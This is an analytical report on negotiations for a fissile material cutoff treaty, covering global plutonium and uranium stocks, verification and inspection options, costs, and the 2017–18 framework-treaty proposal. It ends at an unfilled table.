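The group also considered neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactors and could in theory fuel a weapon. Neptunium is the greater concern because its relevant properties are close to those of highly enriched uranium. Podvig reports that the United States had more than 300 kilograms of separated neptunium. Some experts feared that leaving these elements out would give weapon designers a reason to use them. Many were content to let negotiators or a later treaty body add neptunium if developments justified it. Most wanted to leave out tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts many modern warheads but is not fissile, though a few thought negotiators should still consider it.

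The definition of fissile material also largely determines what counts as producing it. Many experts wanted only enrichment and reprocessing to count, although the IAEA statute's definition would imply that running a power reactor counts too. Some wanted to include earlier stages of the fuel cycle, partly so that the same rules would affect more countries, but they would still have excluded uranium mining and milling. A smaller disagreement concerned laboratories. Exempting them would save inspectors work, but a state could then accumulate material by spreading production over many small sites.

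### How much material already exists

At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that had not been through a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium was in weapons or available for them, but only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium was. At the IAEA's rough figure of 8 kilograms per device, that much plutonium would be enough for 17,500 weapons.

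| Owner | Plutonium in or available for weapons (tonnes) | Other separated plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 88 | about 106 |
| United States | 38.4 | 49.4 |
| France | about 6 | 99.5 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 | 116.8 |
| China | about 3 | unknown; 0.04 when last reported, for 2016 |
| India | less than 1 | about 10 |
| Japan | none | 44.4 |

Israel, North Korea and Pakistan each had less than a tonne of weapon plutonium. The second column of figures combines very different kinds of plutonium. Most of the American 49.4 tonnes is surplus weapon plutonium, much of it still in weapon components. Russia's share consists of 66 tonnes of civilian plutonium and 40 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that Russia had promised not to use in weapons. Only about 165 of the 430 tonnes was under international safeguards or monitoring.

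These figures are less certain than they look. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, only the American and British figures for weapon material come from official data. Most civilian plutonium figures come from what governments tell the IAEA, and the rest are outside estimates, often with large uncertainties. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says in its 2026 yearbook that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

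### Whether a treaty should reach existing stocks

All the experts accepted a ban on producing new fissile material for weapons. Some thought the treaty should do no more than this. They feared that a broader treaty would lose support and be impossible to verify, and several of them read the Shannon mandate as ruling one out. Others in this group accepted that the mandate left the treaty's scope to negotiators.

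Another proposal, which the group called "non-increase", was to stop weapon stocks from growing from any source. A ban limited to new production would not do this, because a state can add to its weapon material without producing any. Russia, for instance, could move one tonne of its 66 tonnes of civilian plutonium into its weapon stocks, enough for 125 devices by the IAEA's figure. Supporters wanted explicit bans on such diversion and on transfers from other countries. Critics found the idea unclear, or thought a good inspection system would deal with the problem.

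The more ambitious experts wanted the treaty to reduce or eliminate existing stocks. Otherwise, they said, it would neither advance disarmament irreversibly nor give states enough reason to join. Most supporters of including stocks conceded that covering all of them might not be viable, so the group considered the material by type.

Some experts would have included all or part of the material made for weapons, except what was inside the weapons themselves. A few wanted states to declare the material inside weapons too, without inspection. Others answered that inspectors could not distinguish material in weapons from material in other secret forms, and that states' security and non-proliferation commitments would rule out the access inspectors needed.

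Exempting only the material inside weapons would be complicated because countries store their weapons differently. Podvig notes that Pakistan appears to keep at least some of its weapons as components, which it could assemble quickly. A rule that exempted only assembled warheads would expose much of Pakistan's deterrent but not other countries' deployed weapons. The United States kept about 40 tonnes of plutonium as spare warhead cores, and negotiators would have to decide whether those counted as weapons.

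**Material declared excess.** Some governments have announced that they no longer need part of their weapon material. Many experts thought that material declared excess under the treaty should come under permanent inspection. A few warned that binding rules would discourage governments from declaring anything. A few others objected to the idea of "excess", some because it implied that the remaining weapon material was legitimate.

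Voluntary declarations have achieved a good deal. Russia diluted about 500 tonnes of weapon uranium into power-reactor fuel under an agreement with the United States, although this took almost 20 years. But voluntary commitments are easy to reverse. The United States placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards and later withdrew it for naval use. In 2010, Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and left the agreement in October 2025, and the IPFM total for Russia in the table still includes 25 tonnes pledged under it. The United States cancelled its own disposal programme in May 2025 and offered the surplus plutonium to industry. France has said that it will use material from warheads it retired in the 1990s to build new ones as necessary. This record supports the experts who wanted commitments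 to be irreversible. Nobody can really test whether such a requirement would discourage declarations, because no state has faced one.

Some experts wanted states to declare existing submarine fuel and accept some way of checking that it stayed out of weapons, while others considered it outside the treaty's scope. Podvig reported in 2016 that the United States had set aside about 152 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium for its navy, while all navies using highly enriched fuel together consumed about 3.2 tonnes a year. At that rate, the American reserve alone could supply all of them for more than 45 years, so a treaty covering only new production might not affect most naval fuel for decades.

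**Civilian material.** Many experts wanted inspectors to check existing civilian stocks, because a state could divert them to weapons, though some disagreed. These stocks are probably the easiest category to include, since most countries already keep civilian and military material apart. If a treaty left out existing civilian plutonium, plants would have to keep it separate from identical plutonium made after the treaty took effect, and inspectors would have to track the two separately.

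The definition of fissile material also affects the dispute between India and Pakistan over civilian plutonium. India's 10 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium would be enough, by the IAEA's figure, for 1,250 devices, and several Pakistani experts count it as a potential weapon stock. Podvig (2024), in *Taking stock of the fissile material cut-off treaty process*, considers direct use in weapons unlikely and suggests an arrangement that would show India was not using the plutonium that way, while leaving it free to fuel its fast reactors. Under a weapons-grade definition, however, this plutonium would not count as fissile material, so a treaty could include existing stocks, as Pakistan wants, and still not cover the one that its experts most worry about.

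Podvig also argues that the dispute over stocks may matter less in practice than it seems. Any cutoff needs a system for keeping newly made civilian and naval material out of weapons, and the same system could accept old material. A state could hand over what it no longer wanted, or two states could agree to cut their arsenals and place the material from the dismantled warheads under the system. None of this requires the treaty to mention existing stocks. Compulsory reductions short of complete elimination would be harder, because somebody would have to decide how much material each arsenal needs, and Podvig finds it hard to imagine states accepting such a ruling. He does think requiring states to declare their total holdings would make a treaty much more effective for disarmament. But a voluntary system does little to satisfy those who want stocks included because they distrust voluntary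 steps.

### Why old production is hard to account for

Declaring total holdings is also difficult because governments do not know exactly how much material they have made. Some experts warned that old records might not allow a fully accurate account and that errors could lead to false accusations of cheating. Others thought declarations would build trust and provide a starting point for reductions, even if nobody could confirm that they were complete.

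The United States offers the best evidence, as it has published its plutonium accounts from 1944 onwards. Its "inventory difference", as *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the government's 1996 plutonium history, explains, is the gap between the amount in the accounting books and the amount that a physical inventory finds. The U.S. Department of Energy updated the figures in 2012:

| Tonnes of plutonium | To 1994 | To 2009 |
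|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Used, decayed, discarded or transferred | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Adjustment for secret transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Stock that should remain | 102.3 | 97.8 |
| Stock recorded | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The remaining 2.4 tonnes is about 2 per cent of all the plutonium the government produced or acquired. By the IAEA's figure, it is enough for 300 weapons, and it is larger than the weapon plutonium stock of India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

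Theft probably doesn't explain the gap. It shrank by 0.4 tonnes after 1994 because workers found plutonium while cleaning out two old weapon sites, Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington state. The department thinks much of what is left went into waste, in amounts that earlier staff underestimated. It attributes 0.8 tonnes to shipments from Rocky Flats to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s. The weakest records are from before 1970, when measurement was poorer and accountants had fewer computer tools.

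The waste figures are uncertain as well. Between the two reports, the official estimate of plutonium in waste rose from 3.9 to 9.7 tonnes. Most of the increase was plutonium the government had newly discarded, but about 1.4 tonnes came from revised estimates and from a site the first report had left out. *Plutonium wastes from the US nuclear weapons complex*, an outside study from the Institute for Policy Studies, estimates that about 12.7 tonnes were discarded between 1944 and 2009. That is about 3 tonnes more than the official figure, a gap larger than the inventory difference.

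If Russia's accounts of its stock of about 194 tonnes were off by the same 2 per cent, the error would be around 4 tonnes, enough for about 500 weapons. The true error could be smaller or much larger, since Russia has published no comparable history.

The American figures support the experts who doubted that inspectors could verify all past production. They are a weaker argument against declaring current stocks, because a government can measure most of what it holds even if it cannot prove that it never made more. A declared total would still give inspectors a baseline for spotting later increases. The missing tonnes leave an uncertainty of 300 weapons, which makes little difference while the United States and Russia each have thousands of warheads but would be a serious obstacle to cutting their arsenals to a few hundred.

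## How would compliance be checked?

A cutoff would oblige states to declare all newly produced fissile material, so inspectors would have to account for that material and look for undeclared production. The 2014–15 experts agreed that inspections should detect violations in good time, give credible assurance that states were complying, and protect states from frivolous accusations. According to the group's report to the UN General Assembly, they agreed much less on who should employ the inspectors and how much of a country's nuclear industry they would need to visit.

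Podvig, who had advised the group, compared its report with the existing draft treaties, including one that France had tabled in April 2015. In his 2016 paper on the "emerging consensus" he concluded that the drafts with international inspections, and most participants in the discussions, described roughly the same system. Its inspectors would have three tasks:

1. check the declared plants that can produce fissile material;
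2. follow the material those plants produce, to make sure that it never goes into weapons;
3. look for undeclared production.

Podvig set out to find agreement, but found it only on the outline of a verification system. He acknowledged that the details could take many forms, partly because they depend on how negotiators define fissile material. He also left out who would run the system, how to enforce the treaty and when it would take effect.

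### Checking declared plants

In Podvig's outline, each state begins by declaring every plant that can produce fissile material, including idle ones. The treaty's inspectorate then decides how closely to watch each one. A plant that is running, or could restart, gets continuous monitoring. A converted plant or a small laboratory may need only an occasional visit to confirm that nothing has changed. Podvig expected states with long weapon programmes to object to declaring plants they had already dismantled.

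The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) describes what inspectors would do inside the plants. At an ordinary centrifuge plant, which makes fuel for power stations, they mainly need to confirm that nobody is making highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's methods go back to talks among six countries in 1980–83, when plant owners wanted to protect the design of their centrifuges. Inspectors do most of their accounting outside the centrifuge halls, but they can enter the halls a limited number of times without warning. Since 1995 they have also wiped surfaces to collect tiny particles of leaked uranium, which a laboratory can test for enrichment. The results take several weeks, so swipes are better at proving a violation afterwards than at catching it quickly enough to meet the IAEA's goal of detecting secret production of highly enriched uranium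 within a month.

Old military plants complicate this. The centrifuge plant at Novouralsk in Russia probably made highly enriched uranium until the late 1980s, in the same building where it later made power-station fuel. A swipe there could pick up highly enriched particles even if the operator was obeying the treaty. The panel thought laboratories might be able to tell old particles from new ones by their age and isotopic make-up. It also warned that the flexible pipework in Russian-designed plants might let an operator route gas so that it bypassed an inspector's instrument.

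Reprocessing plants are harder still to check. By the panel's figures, a large one needs up to 1,000 inspector-days a year, compared with 150 for a centrifuge plant and 10 for a power reactor. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium by the tonne, whereas centrifuge plants normally contain nothing that could be used directly in a weapon.

### Why accounting is not enough

Once a year the operator of a reprocessing plant cleans it out, and inspectors calculate an inventory difference like the one in the American plutonium accounts:

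inventory difference = opening stock + plutonium received − plutonium shipped or discarded − closing stock

If measurements were perfect, the plutonium accounts would balance unless somebody had removed some, but every figure in them contains an error. Nobody can accurately measure the plutonium in used fuel when it arrives, and the reactor operator's calculation may be off by 3 to 10 per cent or more. The first good measurement comes after workers chop up the fuel and dissolve it in acid. They can then measure the solution in a calibrated tank to within 0.3 to 1 per cent. Later measurements of purified plutonium are accurate to within 0.2 to 0.8 per cent.

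The International Panel on Fissile Materials worked out what this means for a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan, assuming an overall error of 1 per cent:

- The plant processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year.
- About 1 per cent of the fuel is plutonium, which makes 8,000 kilograms.
- An error of 1 per cent in that total is 80 kilograms.
- That is ten times the 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one device, that the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium.

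An operator would need to remove only a thousandth of the year's plutonium to have enough for one bomb. Even if inspectors could measure the year's plutonium to within 0.2 per cent, the error would be 16 kilograms, or two significant quantities.

The chance of catching a diversion is lower than it appears from these figures. If the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation, and inspectors will accept a false alarm in one year out of 20, they would have to ignore any shortfall below about 130 kilograms. If the operator removed exactly that much, measurement errors would hide the loss half the time. Inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of raising the alarm only if the diversion reached about 260 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities.

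Accounting also misses fuel that is never recorded. If workers dissolve an undeclared batch and pipe it around the measuring tank, the declared figures still balance. Because a plant's pipes and vessels can hold a lot of plutonium, a theft from them might not show up until the annual clean-out.

Inspectors therefore have to watch the plant as well as measure its plutonium. Cameras and radiation detectors can follow the fuel from the storage pool to the dissolving tank, and sensors can track the solution from there. Inspectors can also take random samples and compare the amount of plutonium with that of other elements from used fuel, such as curium. An unexpected ratio would suggest that the operator was not running the plant as declared. These checks make it much harder to remove plutonium without leaving some other trace, though they do not reduce the 80-kilogram error.

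Whether an error of that size matters depends on the country. Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues (1996), in *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff*, a study from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, argued that inspectors need not worry about a single significant quantity in states that already have arsenals. Eighty kilograms is about 0.1 per cent of Russia's weapon plutonium. It would matter more in a country with a much smaller stock, but such countries tend to have smaller plants, so their accounting errors seem likely to be smaller too. In 2008 the panel listed a Pakistani plant that could process 10 to 20 tonnes of fuel a year. Fuel irradiated to make weapon-grade plutonium contains about a kilogram of plutonium per tonne, so a 1 per cent error there would be at most 0.2 kilograms a year. Even if an old military plant's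 accounts were ten times less accurate, the error would still be well below one significant quantity.

A more relaxed standard for nuclear-armed states would nevertheless be awkward in a treaty meant to treat all states equally. Most of the 2014–15 experts accepted that methods could vary from plant to plant as long as the obligations were the same, but some wanted the same verification obligations to apply to every state. Schaper (1999), in *Verification of a Fissile Material Cut-Off Treaty*, pointed out that no system catches every violation, and that how much risk of missing one states will tolerate depends on how much they trust one another.

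### Following the material

After material leaves a production plant, inspectors would have to follow it through storage, fuel factories and reactors. Podvig considered it settled that a state could not take material back after submitting it. This would be a change for the five nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose existing agreements with the IAEA let them withdraw material they have voluntarily placed under safeguards. Inspectors would stop following the material only when it no longer met the treaty's definition, for example because a reactor had consumed it or a plant had diluted it.

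Checking civilian material would mostly involve work the IAEA already does in states without nuclear weapons. Imports would follow the same rule as new production, so a state could not get around the ban by buying plutonium abroad. Podvig identified one gap. A party to the treaty could give old weapon material that the treaty did not cover to a state outside it. Even if the treaty banned such transfers, inspectors could detect them only if it covered all fissile material, including what is inside weapons.

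### Finding undeclared production

A state could make fissile material secretly at a declared plant, where routine inspections ought to detect it, or at a hidden one. The usual model for finding hidden plants is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that the IAEA developed after discovering that Iraq had concealed work on enrichment. States that adopt it give inspectors more information and let them take samples at places not declared as nuclear sites. According to the group's report to the UN General Assembly, many experts thought inspectors needed tools to find hidden production in states with uninspected plants, but a few wanted inspectors to check only what states had declared. Some experts thought existing safeguards were enough for states without nuclear weapons, while others wanted all of these states to adopt the Additional Protocol or something similar.

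Reprocessing plants are easier to find than centrifuge plants. A reprocessing plant releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas, when it dissolves used fuel, and unless the operator traps the gas, instruments outside the fence should be able to detect it. An operator who knew that inspectors were coming could stop dissolving fuel until they left, although longer-lived traces might remain in the soil. Centrifuge plants leak very little because the gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an Iranian pilot plant with 1,000 early centrifuges could have made about 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, and inspectors probably could not have detected a plant like it from outside the site.

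Environmental sampling is also less useful in countries that have produced weapon material for decades, since old contamination can cause false alarms. Some of the experts doubted its value there for that reason.

Most of the experts therefore wanted the treaty to allow non-routine inspections, including "challenge" inspections, in which inspectors check one state's accusation against another. These would cost little compared with routine work. Dougherty and colleagues assumed three a year in each of eight nuclear-armed states (all of today's nine except North Korea), with ten inspectors spending 12 days on each, for a total of 2,880 inspector-days and about $23 million a year. To discourage frivolous accusations, they suggested that a state whose challenge turned up nothing might have to pay for the inspection. They also considered a quota of two per country, but noted that states with few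 nuclear sites might find an equal quota unfair.

### Focused and comprehensive inspection

The experts' main disagreement about design concerned how many kinds of plant inspectors should visit.

| | Focused approach | Comprehensive approach |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit | enrichment and reprocessing plants, and places that handle the fissile material they make | all of these, plus most of the remaining fuel cycle, including power reactors and used fuel |
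| What they may miss | used fuel or low-enriched uranium on its way to a hidden plant | a hidden plant with its own undeclared supply |
| Main argument for it | simple, cheaper, and aimed at the plants that matter most | gives a fuller picture, and treats nuclear-armed states more like others |
| Main objection | leaves too much unwatched to create confidence | spends money on material that states are unlikely to divert |

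Both approaches could include a search for undeclared plants, but the comprehensive one would make such plants harder to supply. Ordinary power-station fuel has already gone through much of the separation work needed for weapon-grade uranium, so a secret plant that started with it could be much smaller than one that started with natural uranium. Under the focused approach, inspectors might not notice if this fuel went missing. Some experts suggested a hybrid that would concentrate on the material most attractive to a state that wanted to cheat.

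Cost is the usual argument for the focused approach, but published estimates suggest that it would save less than one might expect. Dougherty and colleagues used a list of about 875 facilities in the eight states and compared three options with the 8,200 inspector-days that the IAEA spent worldwide in 1993:

| Option in the 1996 study | Inspector-days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full IAEA-style inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities | 35,000 | $280 million |
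| The same intensity, but only at enrichment and reprocessing plants and places that handle their fissile products | 29,000 | $230 million |
| All nuclear facilities declared, but with narrower and less intensive inspections | 10,000 | $80 million |

Inspecting a narrower range of facilities reduces the effort by only about 17 per cent, whereas inspecting them less intensively reduces the remaining effort by almost two-thirds. This is because 19 large reprocessing plants, which both approaches would cover, account for most of the work.

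Later figures follow a similar pattern. *Resourcing FM(C)T Inspections* (Mian 2018), a briefing for a UN meeting in New York, cites estimates published in 2010 by Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards. Inspecting 995 facilities would cost $140 million a year, 645 facilities $120 million, and 195 facilities $90 million. Cutting the number of facilities by four-fifths would save only about a third of the cost. For comparison, the IAEA's whole safeguards budget in 2016 was around $110 million.

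All these numbers are rough. The Brookhaven team multiplied its inspector-days by $8,000, while a 1995 IAEA study with a lower total works out to about $5,600 a day. The estimates are also old, and Mian noted that many of the plants on the early lists had since closed. Closed plants take little work to check. Under a 1997 agreement, Russia and the United States monitor each other's shut-down plutonium reactors with no more than 16 person-days a year at each site after the first year.

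At reprocessing plants that are already running, inspectors cannot examine pipes set in concrete or in highly radioactive rooms, so meeting full IAEA standards might be impossible at any price. To save money at these plants, the International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed using automatic monitors and about eight short-notice inspections a year instead of a permanent team. Each plant would need about 200 inspector-days, whereas Dougherty and colleagues had allowed 935. This would reduce the total for their 19 plants from about 17,800 days to 3,800. Inspectors might take longer to notice a diversion, but the panel thought this was much less serious in a state that already had nuclear weapons.

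Participants at a 2013 expert meeting in Ottawa also disagreed about whether costs were a serious obstacle. According to Lindborg's summary of the discussion in *Unjamming the FM(C)T* (2013), the treaty could double the IAEA's costs, depending on its scope, and some participants thought this extremely problematic for an agency already struggling to cover its expenses. But even the highest of these estimates is a small sum for governments that can afford nuclear weapons. Cost therefore looks like a poor reason to reject the treaty, though governments could easily use it as an excuse.

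### Naval fuel and other secrets

The highly enriched uranium that a cutoff would still allow for submarines is hard to monitor. The panel estimated that a new American attack submarine carries about 400 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for 16 weapons by the IAEA's figure. Navies keep the design of their fuel secret because it affects how well a reactor survives nearby explosions and how fast it can increase power.

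The existing rules offer little guidance. Under paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, a state without nuclear weapons can take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use if it tells the IAEA how much it is withdrawing and promises not to make weapons with it. According to Podvig, no state had used this right as of 2016, so nobody had worked out the procedures.

One possible solution is to treat the fuel factory as a "black box". For example, inspectors might measure 500 kilograms of uranium going into the factory, and later confirm that the sealed fuel containers and scrap coming out hold 500 kilograms in total. They would never see how the factory shapes the fuel, but they would know that no uranium had stayed behind.

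For this to work, inspectors need to measure the uranium inside a closed container. Uranium gives off too few neutrons of its own to measure it that way, so the panel proposed firing neutrons at the container and counting the particles that come out. In one experiment with uranium powder of known enrichment, this method measured the total amount of uranium to within about 1 per cent. A reactor core is much bigger and denser, and in the panel's simulation of one, only about 3 per cent of the neutrons got through. The panel expected that to be enough with a strong neutron source. The total amount of uranium need not be sensitive, and the United States has already published the enrichment of its naval fuel.

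The panel would also have the IAEA judge whether each request for naval uranium was plausible, using public information about the ship's power and refuelling schedule. If a request looked too large, the IAEA could warn the treaty's members but could not refuse the request. Once the fuel is in a submarine, inspectors might not see it again for 30 years. But a navy would have to cut into the hull to remove it, so diversion is probably easier at the factory or the fuel store. The simplest solution would be to fuel submarines with low-enriched uranium, as France does, but other navies would have to redesign their reactors.

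Plutonium from dismantled weapons raises a similar problem, because its shape and exact composition are secret. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA developed a way to check the plutonium without revealing these details. A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container, and an "information barrier" hides the detailed readings from the inspector. The inspector sees only a red or green light for each of three questions: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon-grade, and whether there is more than an agreed amount of it.

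Challenge inspections at weapon factories would depend on "managed access", in which the host limits what inspectors can see but must help them answer their question another way. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a detailed example and already allows inspectors into its members' military nuclear sites. The host can cover equipment, shut down computers and take photographs on the inspectors' behalf. One of the inspectors' instruments could in principle identify millions of chemicals, but its database limits it to about 3,000 related to chemical weapons, and the inspectors leave its hard drive behind.

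The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggested similar tools for a cutoff. Reprocessing needs concrete walls one to two metres thick, which an ultrasonic gauge might detect. A simple Geiger counter could then show whether the room behind them was highly radioactive, without identifying any weapon material inside. The panel thought that swipe samples, one of the IAEA's best tools elsewhere, would reveal too much in a weapon factory.

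Governments may not accept even this much. The United States reserved the right in its Additional Protocol to keep the IAEA away from activities of "direct national security significance". By 2008 the US defence department had used this exemption for all of the department's sites.

### What more study could settle

The 2014–15 experts repeatedly recommended further technical work, particularly on naval fuel and on protecting secrets. Some of the open questions are technical. Engineers could test whether neutron measurements work on a real submarine core, laboratories could find out how reliably they can date uranium particles from a plant with decades of contamination, and analysts could produce a current cost estimate. In 2018 Mian noted that there was no open database of the facilities a treaty might cover.

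Other questions that look technical require political decisions. A physicist can calculate that inspectors have an even chance of missing 130 kilograms of plutonium, but governments have to decide whether to accept that risk. The choice between focused and comprehensive inspection depends partly on whether nuclear-armed states will accept the burdens that other states already bear. Some of the experts also thought it impossible to discuss inspection tools in depth before negotiators had settled what the treaty would cover.

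The Trilateral Initiative shows how little a technical solution can achieve on its own. Its working group found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from checking the plutonium, and by 2002 it had essentially finished a model legal agreement. But neither Russia nor the United States put the system into practice. The panel attributes this partly to the Bush administration's rejection of disarmament commitments made under President Clinton. The United States was also disappointed that Russia planned to submit plutonium recast into two-kilogram balls rather than the original weapon components.

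The Bush administration's case against verifying a cutoff mixed the two kinds of question. The administration argued that even inspections intrusive enough to compromise "core national security interests", and too expensive for many countries, would not give it high confidence that others were complying. Better instruments can make inspections less intrusive and less expensive, and evidence since then suggests that both problems are more manageable than the administration claimed. But governments cannot determine from a study how much confidence they should demand.

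### Who would inspect and who would judge

The experts agreed that the treaty would need a conference of all its members, a smaller executive council and a secretariat. Some wanted the IAEA to do the inspecting, because it has experience and already works in most countries. Others preferred a new body, because the treaty's members might differ from the IAEA's and the agency had little experience of plants outside its safeguards. In a SIPRI policy paper, Kelley and Kile (2012) challenged the common assumption that the IAEA should do this work, citing technical and organisational constraints. One compromise in the experts' report was a separate executive council within the IAEA, which would let the treaty's members make the decisions while using the agency's inspectors. That seems sensible, since a new inspectorate would have to recruit many of the same specialists.

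Enforcement is a harder problem. The experts agreed that governments should be mainly responsible for judging whether a state had broken the treaty, and many wanted to start with consultations so that the accused state would cooperate. If those failed, the members could refer the case to the UN Security Council. But the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can each veto the Council's decisions, and a cutoff is largely meant to bind them. The experts considered going to the General Assembly, which cannot impose penalties, or writing penalties into the treaty, such as suspending a violator from the treaty's decision-making bodies. Neither would put much pressure on a major power.

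The experts also disagreed about how easily states should be able to leave the treaty. All accepted a right to withdraw, with advance notice and continuing obligations for material already under inspection. A few thought the treaty should end if a state with uninspected fissile material left. This would reassure that state's rivals, but it would also let one government end the treaty for everyone. Others objected that the proposal singled out particular states.

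Entry into force raises the same difficulty. If any 40 ratifications were enough, the treaty could take effect without a single nuclear-armed state. Many experts thought that requiring only a total number of ratifications would damage the treaty's credibility, and wanted to require ratification by a specified number of states with uninspected plants. Others proposed counting states that can enrich or reprocess, though it might be hard to agree on which ones qualify. Requiring all nine nuclear-armed states to ratify would let any one of them, including Pakistan, block the treaty, much as members of the Conference on Disarmament already can. Requiring only six would avoid that, but those six would have to stop production while three possible rivals could continue.

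## What did the 2017–18 preparatory group add?

The 2017–18 preparatory group took up the questions the first group had left open, from the definition of fissile material to the conditions for entry into force, but did not settle them. The most useful idea in its report was a way to build the treaty in stages, so that governments could begin without first agreeing on what to do about existing stocks.

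The experts first met from 31 July to 11 August 2017 and finished on 8 June 2018. Their task included examining the 2014–15 report and possibly making recommendations about it (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2017). Their own 30-page report, *High-Level Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty Expert Preparatory Group* (United Nations, 2018), came out in July 2018 as document A/73/159.

### A menu instead of a draft

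The experts called their report a "plain-language menu of potential treaty elements", and added considerations for negotiators to weigh. Such a menu still has to be turned into a draft treaty. Diplomats usually negotiate from a single text, with square brackets around the words still in dispute. For example, an article on definitions might begin "uranium enriched to [20] [90] per cent or more", and the negotiators would argue until they agreed on one number. A menu describes both thresholds and the reasons for each, but does not provide the text of the article.

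This format is easier for outsiders to read. It is also easier for experts to accept, because one government's preferred option can go on the list without displacing another's. *Talks to ban nuclear materials need a fresh start* (Meyer, 2018) quotes the group's statement that "no attempt was made to narrow this range of substantive options". Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, thought the closed meetings had given the experts no incentive to compromise.

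The 2014–15 discussions had produced four definitions of fissile material and at least three options each for how to treat existing stocks, what inspections would cover and who would employ the inspectors. Choosing one option for each gives at least 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 possible treaties, many of which make little sense. For example, a government that wanted the treaty to cover only weapons-grade material would be unlikely to pay inspectors to watch ordinary power-station fuel. Experts could in principle discard such combinations without asking any government to give up a position it held.

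### The two reports compared

| Issue | 2014–15 report | 2017–18 report | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | views of "most", "many", "some" or "few" experts | menu of options, with considerations for negotiators | clearer for a future negotiator |
| Scope | from a ban on new production alone to cuts in existing stocks | still open, but a framework treaty could postpone the choice | same dispute, with a possible way to start without settling it |
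| Definitions | four main options | still open | little |
| Verification | focused, comprehensive or hybrid; more technical work needed | still several models; experts should study how each would work in practice | clearer research task |
| Institutions | the IAEA, a new body, or a separate council within the IAEA | still several models; experts should study the resources they need | clearer research task |
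| Entry into force | a total number of ratifications, or ratification by particular kinds of state | a framework could take effect before its protocols | possible entry in stages |
| Negotiating forum | the Conference on Disarmament | the Conference on Disarmament | nothing |

Meyer found that preferences on scope, definitions, verification and legal matters had changed little since 2015. Heidi Hulan, who chaired the group, saw more progress, saying that its report had "further distilled" the possible provisions and left little to do except negotiate (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty*). Both could be right, since experts can describe two options more clearly without bringing them closer together.

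The two reports are best read together, since the earlier one contains many of the arguments behind the options. The UN General Assembly later referred to reading them together in resolution 73/65.

### A framework treaty with protocols

One possibility the experts suggested was an "initial framework or umbrella treaty" that would enter into force first. States would then negotiate two or more protocols, perhaps to a set timetable. Each protocol would be a further agreement attached to the main treaty, with its own obligations.

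The idea was older than the group. Brazil had put it to the Conference on Disarmament in June 2010 as a way out of the impasse. In February 2018, four months before the experts finished, Marcelo Câmara of the Brazilian foreign ministry and Zia Mian of Princeton University presented a more detailed version at the group's open meeting in New York. Câmara and Mian (2018), in *Proposal for a Framework Agreement Structure of a Treaty on Fissile Material*, divided the treaty into three parts:

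1. **The umbrella treaty** would set out the objectives, the definitions and the rules for joining, amendment and entry into force. It would also contain a schedule for negotiating the protocols. Members would report regularly on their policies and submit an annual inventory of their fissile material.
2. **The first protocol** would ban production for weapons and put all new production under safeguards. It would also put existing civilian material under safeguards, along with military material that governments had declared excess. It could cover the dismantling of old military plants too.
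3. **The second protocol** would deal with existing weapon material. States would declare what had come out of dismantled warheads, or was in warheads awaiting dismantlement, and commit to treating it as excess and placing it under safeguards. Material from later arms cuts would follow the same route.

For the first protocol, inspectors could mostly use existing IAEA safeguards or something close to them. For the second, they would need managed access while the material was still in a classified shape, and could switch to ordinary safeguards once the owner had converted it.

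Russia's plutonium shows how the two protocols would divide existing stocks. Russia held roughly 194 tonnes at the start of 2025. The first protocol would cover the 66 tonnes of civilian plutonium, but the 88 tonnes in weapons or available for them would not be covered until the second. The other 40 tonnes are weapon-grade plutonium that Russia had promised not to use in weapons. These would presumably come under the first protocol too, because, according to Podvig, Russia has already identified about 50 tonnes of weapon-related plutonium as excess. But Russia has since left the agreement under which it was to dispose of much of this plutonium, and it might not stand by the earlier declaration in a new treaty.

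Câmara and Mian estimated that the first protocol would bring about half of all fissile material under safeguards, measured by the number of weapons it could make. They put the world's stocks at more than 200,000 weapons' worth, with just under 100,000 of that outside weapon programmes. These numbers are high partly because they assumed a weapon needs only 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, 5 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium, or 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, well below the amounts the IAEA uses. Inspectors also already cover some of this material, which makes the gain smaller. At the start of 2025, about 165 of the 430 tonnes of separated plutonium outside weapon programmes were under international safeguards or monitoring, so the protocol could add at most 265 tonnes.

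### How the dispute over stocks could wait

A made-up example shows how the stages would work. Two rivals each produce 40 kilograms of weapon plutonium a year. The smaller one has 400 kilograms when the umbrella treaty takes effect, and the larger one has 800. The first protocol takes effect two years later, and both stop producing. Under the second protocol, the larger state gives up 240 kilograms from warheads that it has dismantled. The smaller state has dismantled none. At the IAEA's 8 kilograms per device, the balance develops as follows:

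| Stage | Smaller state | Larger state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
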